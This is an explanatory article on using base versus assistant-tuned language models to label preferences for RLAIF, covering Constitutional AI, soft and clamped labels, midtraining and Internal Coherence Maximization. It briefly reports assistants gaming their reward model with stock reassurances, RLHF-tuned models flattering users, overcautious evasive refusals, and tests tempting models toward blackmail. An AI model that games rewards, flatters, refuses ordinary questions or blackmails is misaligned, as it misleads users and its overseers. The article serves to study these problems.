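# Base models or assistant-tuned models as sources of preference labels

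## How a language model labels preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way of training an AI assistant in which a language model replaces human raters. The model compares two responses to the same prompt and labels one as preferable, for instance as less harmful. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and train the assistant on them. They have to choose which model to use as the labeler. It can be a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or an assistant-tuned model, which is a base model further trained to follow instructions or to produce responses that raters like. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the labeler as any off-the-shelf model, "pre-trained or instruction-tuned". The earlier *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used labelers of both kinds.

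Much of the method's appeal is its low price. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert also offers the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but a labeler's consistent bias carries into every batch, so the choice of labeler deserves some care.

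### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The result is a base model, which will continue any document but has no settled tendency to answer questions. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. To get a judgement from a base model, one has to arrange the text so that the judgement is the most likely continuation.

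Instruction tuning usually comes next. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, in a fixed chat format with special tokens that mark the boundaries between turns. After this, the model reliably replies to instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each step. The researchers then fitted a reward model, which they call a preference model, to these choices. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses the crowdworkers would have favoured. Finally, the training algorithm samples responses from the policy (the model being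 trained), scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. RLAIF follows the same process but uses a language model in place of some or all of the people who choose.

Real pipelines depart from the textbook order. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues applied RLHF to pretrained models without instruction tuning them first. Lee and colleagues labeled with versions of Google's PaLM 2 that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues used instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All of these models count as assistant-tuned, but a finding about a labeler trained in one of these ways may not apply to a labeler trained in another.

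### What "harmless" means

Researchers working on harmlessness have never defined it very tightly. Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the word for themselves. To gather data, the workers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, then marked the more harmful of two responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues count a response as harmful if it harms the user or gives help that the user could use to cause harm.

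On either understanding, an assistant can be perfectly harmless by refusing everything, which conflicts with helpfulness. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. The assistant that Anthropic trained on both kinds of data often declined controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. For their own comparison tests, they changed the instructions, telling workers to choose between two equally harmless responses by preferring the one that engages with the request and explains the objection.

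Which response counts as less harmful depends on the instructions given to raters. For example, a user might want to break into a neighbour's wifi. One response says only "I can't answer that", and another explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Under the older instructions, a rater could reasonably pick the refusal or hesitate between the two. Under the newer ones, the explanation is the better choice. A labeler that leans towards refusals will therefore look accurate against human choices made under the older instructions but inaccurate against those made under the newer ones.

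### From two responses to a soft label

The standard labeling procedure comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. They sampled two responses from the assistant to a prompt that was likely to draw out harmful behaviour. They then built a text containing the conversation so far, a written principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:". Before this text they placed a few worked examples in the same format. One of their principles asks for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which they judged to give a more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout.

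The labeler does not have to write anything. The researchers look at the probability it assigns to each of the two possible answers as the next piece of text. Models report these as log-probabilities, so one exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

In the wifi case, if (A) is the explanation and (B) is the bare refusal, the labeler might return log-probabilities of −0.868 and −1.273, which are probabilities of 0.42 and 0.28. The remaining 0.30 belongs to other continuations, such as "Both" or a line break, and normalisation discards it. The label is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6 in favour of (A). If the refusal were replaced with a response that names an app for the break-in, the probabilities might become 0.686 and 0.014, and the label would be 0.98.

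Normalising the two answer probabilities hides how small they are. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002 give a label of 0.6, just as 0.6 and 0.4 do, although a labeler that returned them would hardly be treating the text as a multiple-choice question. Worked examples in the prompt help prevent this, and a base model needs them more than an assistant-tuned model does because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

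Lee and colleagues use nearly the same recipe, with "1" and "2" as the answer tokens. They also correct for position bias, a labeler's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. They run every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and average the results. If a response gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. If a labeler gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, both responses average 0.5, which means no preference.

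A label such as 0.6 is a soft label. A hard label records only the winner, as 1 or 0, and so treats the close call the same as the app for breaking into wifi. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, and suspected that this was because the labeler's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often it was right. They based this finding on a qualitative impression of the trained assistants' responses, gave no figures, and used a base model as the labeler. The finding bears on the choice between labelers only by inference. If soft labels help because the probabilities are well calibrated, they should help less when they come from a labeler with worse calibration.

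According to Lambert, developers now more commonly have the labeler write out its reasoning and then select an answer, rather than read probabilities off the answer tokens. Such a model is called a generative reward model, and NVIDIA released the one it used for RLHF along with the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The labeler has typically named the winner in its reasoning before it reaches the answer, so the probability of that answer is close to 1. Getting a soft label therefore requires sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging over them, which multiplies the compute needed.

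### From labels to reward

A reward model gives each response its own score, while a label concerns a pair. The usual bridge between them is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores a and b, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that the first one wins at

q = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = a − b

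Only the gap d matters. Adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Training makes q match the label p. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which Lee and colleagues apply to soft labels in just this form:

L = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

To find the gap that minimises the loss, differentiate with respect to d. The derivative of q is q(1 − q), and after cancellation the derivative of L is simply q − p. It is zero when q = p. The second derivative, q(1 − q), is always positive, so this is the only minimum. Solving 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = p for d gives

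d = log(p / (1 − p))

Each label therefore sets a target for the difference between two scores.

| Label p | Odds | Target score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 1 (hard label) | – | no finite value |

The target gap grows faster as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about one unit, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.999 adds three. When the labeler reads the responses in only one order, p / (1 − p) equals P(A) / P(B), so the target gap is the difference between the two log-probabilities the labeler returned. In the first wifi example, that is −0.868 minus −1.273, or 0.41. The labeler's confidence therefore goes into the reward without any correction.

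With a hard label of 1, the derivative is q − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. In practice, they stop separating because training ends or because other pairs favor a smaller gap. The harm comes from rounding the labeler's probabilities to make hard labels. If the labeler's probability is 0.6 for each of a hundred near-identical pairs, rounding turns all hundred labels into 1 and the scores separate without limit. If the developer instead draws each label at random with probability 0.6, about sixty are 1 and forty are 0, and the best fit is again a gap of 0.41. Even with soft labels, no reward model matches every target, because one set of parameters has to serve all the pairs.

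The size of the gap affects how much reinforcement learning changes the policy. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. This penalty is commonly the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight β. Under that penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the initial odds between any two responses by exp(d/β), where d is the gap between their rewards. With β = 1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by 1.5, and a gap of 3.89 multiplies them by 49. With β = 0.5, the factors are 2.25 and 2,401. An overconfident labeler therefore changes the policy a lot, even on pairs it labels wrongly.

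The "direct" form of RLAIF that Lee and colleagues propose leaves out the reward model. Instead, the labeler rates a single response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler assigns to each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. This method doesn't require fitting a score gap, but the reward still depends directly on the labeler's probabilities.

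### What now counts as a base model

All this assumes that one can tell a base model from a tuned one. That was fairly easy in 2022, but it has become harder because pretraining data now includes the kind of material that used to be introduced only during instruction tuning.

Some assistant text enters base models' training data by accident, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) contrasts two families of open models, Pythia, whose training corpus predates the availability of assistant transcripts in any quantity, and OLMo 2, whose corpus contains them. For similar reasons, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and notes that training on other models' output can't be ruled out for newer ones such as Llama or Mistral.

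Most of the blurring is deliberate, though. Many developers now insert a stage called midtraining between pretraining and tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) observes that the term has no standard definition, and describes the data as more specialised than in pretraining, often including "instruction-formatted data". According to the *Olmo 3* report, 6.1% of the model's 100 billion midtraining tokens are instruction data, and about 8.3% are "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning that other models wrote. Together these make up roughly a quarter of one percent of the base model's training data. But they came late, and the report cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The developers had a good reason to include this material, because in a test with and without it, the version with it scored higher on every group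 of base-model benchmarks, averaging 50.7 against 48.8.

An outsider also cannot reliably detect such data by looking for chat formatting in the model's output, because the developers may have removed that formatting before training. When Ettinger and colleagues left the special turn-marking tokens in the midtraining data, the model produced them during tests. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. They therefore removed the chat formatting and kept the conversations as ordinary text.

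NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra describes training data even closer to preference labeling. The base model's pretraining mix includes synthetic data in the style of instruction tuning and a large set of synthetic multiple-choice questions. It also includes multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with reasoning written by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an assistant-tuned model from Alibaba. Choosing (A) or (B) on ethical grounds would therefore be much like a task this base model was trained on, with training material that partly reflects an assistant's moral reasoning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a midtraining stage that mixes the pretraining corpora with a large collection of instructions and responses covering dialogue, mathematics and code.

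Definitions of "base model" have not kept up with changes in midtraining. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, reserves the word "base" for models without any post-training and describes midtraining as a part of pretraining that uses unlabeled text. The Olmo 3 and Nemotron base models meet the first condition but don't fit the second well. Their midtraining data includes instructions paired with good responses, which amount to labeled text.

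The American developer Arcee AI released two base models from one training run. In its *Trinity Large* announcement, the company states that most "base" releases "have some instruction data baked in", and offers a checkpoint called TrueBase that has none. TrueBase stops at 10 trillion tokens. The ordinary base version continues to 17 trillion, through the later phases in which, as VentureBeat reported, developers typically introduce instruction data. The *Trinity-Large-Base* model card is still accurate in placing that checkpoint before any instruction tuning, because the instruction data was added during pretraining and tuning is a separate, later stage. Comparing the two models as labelers would not isolate the effect of instruction data, since any difference could also come from the extra 7 trillion tokens. TrueBase was probably still trained on some machine-written text, because the full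 dataset included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic material.

Base models still differ from assistant-tuned ones. *Who Put the I in AI?* tracks a behaviour related to how models report on themselves, and finds that it stays flat in the OLMo base model across four trillion tokens of text that includes assistant transcripts. Seeing transcripts among trillions of other tokens evidently influences a model less than tuning it to be an assistant. This result concerns self-report and may not hold for judgements of harm. Still, it suggests that "base" is a matter of degree, and that older comparisons of labelers separate the two kinds of model more cleanly than recent ones, though they tested much weaker models.

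A fair comparison needs a base model and a tuned model of the same lineage, so that the tuning is the only difference. Such pairs are fairly easy to find among open models. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoint from every stage, so researchers could in principle test a labeler before and after each kind of tuning. NVIDIA released the base version of its 550-billion-parameter model. On Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection includes a trillion-parameter base model alongside the tuned versions, and DeepSeek offers a base checkpoint for V4-Flash, from its 2026 series. But Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, as Ettinger and colleagues point out. For the leading proprietary systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, outsiders can use the assistant but cannot download the base weights, so only the companies themselves can compare the two kinds of labeler on the strongest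 models.

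## How Constitutional AI used both kinds of labeler

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. They trained some assistants on harmlessness labels from a base model and others on labels from an assistant-tuned one. Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. The paper doesn't establish which kind of labeler is better, because the researchers chose each labeler to suit a particular way of producing labels, and several other things changed along with the labeler.

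### Testing label accuracy

Before training any assistant on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could tell which of two responses was better. The test had 438 questions, with the researchers' own rankings as the answer key. Earlier work at Anthropic supplied 221 of the questions. Models had already scored well over 90% on those, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including some in which an evasive reply is the wrong answer.

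The researchers gave the questions to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences, and to language models that answered in the multiple-choice format. Larger language models did better. Writing out reasoning before answering improved the larger models' results significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning added a small further improvement. The researchers predicted from the trend that language models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with reward models trained on human preferences.

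This test is the closest the paper comes to directly comparing the two kinds of labeler. The researchers write in the text that they tested both pretrained models and models trained with RLHF to be helpful, but they mention only pretrained models in the caption to their results, and they quote no accuracy for either kind. The test is good evidence that scale and reasoning make labels more accurate, but weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

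### What the two arms had in common

Both arms of the training experiment began from the same kind of assistant. The researchers took a model trained to be helpful but not harmless and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They had it criticise each reply using a written principle and then rewrite it, four times over. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten replies and ordinary helpful ones. Reinforcement learning started from the resulting assistant, which also wrote the response pairs for labeling. The researchers suspected that using the same assistant for both would help, because the reward model would learn from responses similar to those it later had to score.

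Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a pretrained model wrote the other 140,335. Each prompt had one pair of responses, for a total of 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, all labeled by AI. The reward model also trained on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from crowdworkers, so AI labels made up 57% of its training data. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and hyperparameters.

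An assistant-tuned model and human raters therefore shaped the policy even in the arm where a base model judged harm, so changing the harm labeler changed only part of what the policy learned from.

### The base-model arm

In this arm, a pretrained model labeled each pair, using worked examples and the normalized probabilities of the two answers. Most of the 16 principles are slightly different wordings of an instruction to choose the less harmful response, but some use other criteria. One is to choose the more family-friendly response, another is to choose the response that sounds most like Martin Luther King or Gandhi, and several include instructions to avoid preachy or accusatory responses. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

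Drawing one principle at random for each comparison averages over all the principles and takes little compute. Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, the reward model fits the mean label over many similar pairs. If half the principles give a response 0.9 and the other half give it 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the target score gap is 0.85. Using a single principle for every comparison would give a gap of either 2.20 or zero, depending on its wording.

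Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, considered labeling every pair under every principle and averaging the results, but left this to future work because of the compute required. Doing this for the 2022 data would have required 2.9 million labels. The evidence that drawing principles at random made the reward model more robust is only qualitative. Bai and colleagues found that adding principles at the earlier rewriting stage did not significantly change harmlessness scores.

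The finding that soft labels beat hard ones comes from this arm alone. The researchers' explanation was that the labels were well calibrated. To support it, they plotted a 52-billion-parameter labeler's probabilities against how often it was right on their test questions, and judged the match reasonably good. The plot is weak evidence. Even if it covered all 438 questions and these fell evenly into ten bins, each bin would hold about 44, and a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers had also written the test questions to have a right answer, whereas two responses sampled from the same assistant may often be equally good.

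### The reasoning arm and its clamped labels

For the other arm, Bai and colleagues had the labeler reason in writing before it chose. They used the helpful RLHF model because it typically wrote better reasoning than the pretrained one. They recast the prompt as a conversation, started the assistant's reply with "Let's think step-by-step", and supplied worked examples with handwritten reasoning. This labeler was assistant-tuned in a narrow sense, since it was trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone. A model also trained to refuse harmful requests might label differently, so results from this arm are only indirect evidence about such models.

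Because the reasoning usually stated which response was better, the labels came out close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. Averaging over five samples per pair would have required about 914,000 pieces of reasoning, and five samples that agreed would still have produced a label near 1. The researchers instead clamped the labels to a fixed range, replacing any probability outside it with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60%, which they used for their main results, improved them further. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more extreme responses.

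The target score gap for a label p is log(p / (1 − p)), so clamping p at 0.6 caps the gap at log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

| Labeler's probability | Target gap, no clamping | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

With a drift penalty of weight β = 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of a response labeled 0.999 by 1.5 instead of 999.

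Most of the reasoning labels were near 0 or 1, so clamping turned most of them into 0.4 or 0.6. The clamped labels still showed which response the labeler preferred, but no longer how confident it was. They would be well calibrated only if the labeler were right 60% of the time, and the accuracy test suggests it was right more often. Clamping therefore probably replaced overconfident labels with underconfident ones, but the assistants still improved.

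Soft labels may have helped in the base-model arm because they were well calibrated, or simply because they kept the score gaps finite, as clamped labels do. Rounding the base model's labels to 0.4 and 0.6 would have been a useful test, because it removes the calibration but keeps the limit on the gaps.

Clamping has a cost when some bad responses are much worse than others. Take the user who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. With the soft labels from the earlier example, the explanation of why this is wrong scores 0.41 above the bare refusal and 3.89 above the response that names an app for the break-in. Now suppose a reasoning labeler ranks the explanation first, the refusal second and the app last, with near certainty on every pair. All three pairs get a clamped label of 0.6. No set of scores can put every pair 0.41 apart, because the gap between first and last is the sum of the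 two smaller gaps. If each smaller gap is x, setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

1 / (1 + exp(−x)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)) = 1.2

so x is about 0.27. The explanation scores 0.27 above the refusal and 0.54 above the app. The order survives, but the reward for refusing rather than naming the app is now no larger than the reward for explaining rather than refusing.

### How the trained assistants behaved

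Crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time, choosing between their responses at each step. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo scores, a type of chess rating in which only the differences matter. Assistants from both arms scored as significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, and were almost never evasive. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels declined to respond, while the assistant from the reasoning arm objected to theft and suggested applying for assistance programmes. Some of the advantage in harmlessness scores comes from the newer instructions to raters, which favoured engaged replies.

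The two arms differed much less from each other. The assistant from the reasoning arm seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one from the base-model arm. The researchers collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 model snapshots, so each snapshot took part in about 680 on average. With so few comparisons per snapshot, a slight difference could easily be noise.

Too much reinforcement learning made the assistants worse. Some became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to such prompts. Asked whether white people are superior, one over-trained assistant rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were.

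Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Even a small flaw can have a large effect. If a comforting phrase adds 0.3 to the reward of any reply, the best policy under a drift penalty with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of using the phrase by about 20, and longer training brings the policy closer to that point. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses, which seemed to help. They also credit randomly chosen principles and soft or clamped labels with making responses more varied and better.

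The researchers don't attribute the problem to one arm, so we can infer little from it about which labeler is better. The assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a similar problem. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

### Why the comparison is confounded

The two arms differed in more than the labeler.

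| | Base-model arm | Reasoning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Pretrained model | Model trained with RLHF to be helpful |
| Prompt | Plain text with a multiple-choice question | Conversation |
| Worked examples | Questions with answers | Questions with reasoning and answers |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Labels | Soft | Clamped to 40–60% |

Any of these differences could account for the small gap in results. Reasoning raised accuracy on the 438 questions, so it might have made the assistant more harmless whichever model did the reasoning. Bai and colleagues also asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in a separate set of 254 conversations, and both worked examples and written reasoning significantly improved accuracy.

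Clamping also changed the strength of the training signal. A pair that the base model labeled 0.98 had a target gap of 3.89, almost ten times the maximum in the reasoning arm, yet the reinforcement learning settings stayed the same. Unless the training software rescaled the rewards, the policy in the reasoning arm received a smaller reward for each improvement in harmlessness. It still ended up slightly more harmless than the policy trained on the base model's labels, perhaps because better labels made up for the weaker signal, or because the weaker signal prevented some over-training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

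To isolate the effect of tuning, the researchers would have needed a base model that reasoned before answering and an RLHF model that didn't, with the same limits on the labels throughout. Kundu and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison, but it tested principles rather than tuning. They trained two reward models using the same questions, response pairs and labeler, changing only the principles in the prompt. One set targeted specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other was about which response was best for humanity. They could therefore attribute the second reward model's better detection of ordinary harms to its principles.

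### What Anthropic has disclosed since

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues again used a base model as the labeler, this time with 175 billion parameters, and kept the worked examples, random principles and soft labels. Reward models trained on its best-for-humanity labels beat one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful response. A base model could evidently judge harm well even with very general instructions. But Kundu and colleagues didn't try an assistant-tuned labeler, so the result doesn't show that a base model was the better choice.

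Anthropic's more recent documents describe a larger role for Claude, its assistant-tuned model. Anthropic said when it published a new constitution in January 2026 that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses". These rankings are effectively preference labels, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it turns them into rewards.

The constitution has changed as much as the labeler. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out priorities and the reasons for them in the 84-page *Claude's Constitution*, rather than standalone principles. They warn that training on narrow rules can have broad effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. The stock reassurances of 2022 look like a mild case of this problem. A labeler applying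 the new document has to weigh several priorities against one another, whereas the 2022 labeler compared two responses against a sentence or two. The change plausibly favours a model trained on the document, though this is an inference.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one pipeline in which Claude drafts a request for advice about an ethical dilemma, improves the draft, answers it, and then rewrites the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues tested the trained models in scenarios that tempted them into acts such as blackmail. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 19%. This pipeline produces example responses, not preference labels, so it shows only that an assistant-tuned model can apply a constitution usefully. Base models still have a use too, since Anthropic used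 a pretrained model to write some of the fictional stories about well-behaved AIs that it trains on.

The same researchers found a weakness in the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. They had generated transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations, and wanted to keep the good ones for training. Filtering with a language model as judge reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the reward model's score worked even less well. They believe the reward model was "not well calibrated" about appropriate behaviour in such situations, by which they seem to mean that its judgement was poor, rather than that its probabilities were off. Most of Anthropic's training data on helpfulness and harmlessness at the time came from ordinary chat. A reward model may therefore fail in situations its labels never covered, whichever kind of model supplied the labels.

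People still supply some preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowdworkers' tasks and synthetic data from other models among its training sources. Its account of the training process doesn't specify which models label preferences or whether any is a base model.

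## The case for base models as labelers

Anthropic now gives Claude a large role in judging responses, but some of its own researchers have made the case for base models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining already gives a model rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers therefore shouldn't need to teach the model much about these concepts afterwards. They need to get it to use what it already knows, which is called elicitation.

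On this view, tuning a labeler on human preferences trains it to repeat the raters' mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the same researchers' summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, warns that RLHF can produce models that tell people what they hope to hear, whether or not it is true. A labeler with that tendency could pass it on to any assistant trained on its labels.

The worry grows as models take on work that people can't check. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has an objective answer, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their human annotators were right 60% of the time. A Llama base model reached about 80% using labels it had produced itself, nearly the same as with correct labels. Harmlessness has no objective answer of this kind, and researchers usually count a harmlessness label as right when it matches the judgement of human raters. A labeler that judged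 harm better than the raters would therefore score lower for disagreeing with them.

Another argument for base models is that tuning may reduce the variety of values learned from pretraining text, as Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) suggest in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They have base models produce labels on behalf of a particular group, such as Nigerians or Republicans, and then give those labels to tuned models as examples.

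Raters have some influence on recent base models, because these models were trained on some text written by tuned assistants. The argument for base models as labelers is clearest for a model trained without instruction data, such as Arcee's TrueBase.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

A base model often judges badly when its prompt contains no worked examples (zero-shot prompting). Llama's base models scored about 50% this way on a two-way preference test, no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues propose Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that instead labels a whole dataset together, without human labels. It searches for the set of labels that fit one another best according to the base model.

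Each item is a claim to label True or False, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Every pair of responses also appears with the claim reversed. To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labeled items as worked examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

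M(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled items)

Here D is the labeled dataset, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the examples. Unfortunately, "everything is True" is also such a rule. The algorithm therefore checks logical consistency too, by counting contradictions C(D), such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as True. The full score is

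U(D) = α M(D) − C(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

They give an example with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label these claims, but only four make exactly one claim true in each opposed pair. Labeling claims 2 and 4 True should score highest, because a model given honesty labeled as the harmless option will predict the same label for writing correct code. The paper gives no probabilities for the example, but invented ones show how the score works.

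| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | α M | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row are coherent. They result from reading "harmless" as "harmful", and only the model's prior sense of the word counts against them. The all-True labeling in the last row is a bigger problem. It still scores highest even though the formula counts each of its two contradictions twice, because a penalty of 4 matters very little at α = 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in the labels, so the algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

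No computer could try every labeling of a realistic dataset, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. It starts by giving random labels to about eight items. At each step it picks an item, favouring those logically connected to items it has already labeled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the algorithm tries each consistent way of labeling the two clashing items and keeps the one with the highest score. It then compares the new score with the old one.

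The algorithm always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score by s with probability exp(−s/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on. With the paper's settings, T starts at 10, so the algorithm keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time. By the thousandth step T is about 1.3, and it keeps the same change 2% of the time. The search can return to items it has already labeled, so it can correct early mistakes. On average it takes two to four steps per item.

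ICM produces hard labels, which developers can use as worked examples or to train a reward model. It does not use the soft labels that Bai and colleagues found so helpful, so its success would not show that base models are well calibrated.

### Labels from Llama against labels from GPT-4o

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models on labels from three sources and measured their accuracy on held-out items. The most relevant dataset is Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user query. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and the GSM8K task here is to check solutions to school mathematics problems.

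| Task | Trained on dataset's own labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, training on labels from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, worked better than training on human labels or labels from GPT-4o, OpenAI's assistant-tuned model. Wen and colleagues note that GPT-4o's labels did about as well as human ones, and suggest that human training data may limit how well commercial models judge helpfulness and harmlessness. This is the most concrete version of the claim about raters' errors, but similar results for GPT-4o and human labels on one dataset are weak evidence for it.

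The 2.8-point lead is modest. It amounts to about 26 of the 933 test pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points from the choice of test pairs alone. The human training labels were also relatively weak, since each came from one annotator, while the test key came from a majority vote of four.

The larger gap on TruthfulQA should count for less, because the consistency rule for this dataset relied on the answer key, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The rule specified which answers to a question had the same truth value. If London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to one question, a confident label for London also determines the labels for the other two.

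The comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the assistant-tuned labeler, GPT-4o, and the base model, Llama, come from different companies and differ in size. They also labeled the data differently. GPT-4o judged each item separately, with no examples, and the researchers took the majority of ten answers. Llama's labels came from a search over the whole dataset that didn't allow contradictions. Llama was also learning from its own labels, which may suit it better than another model's. In a separate test, its own labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors.

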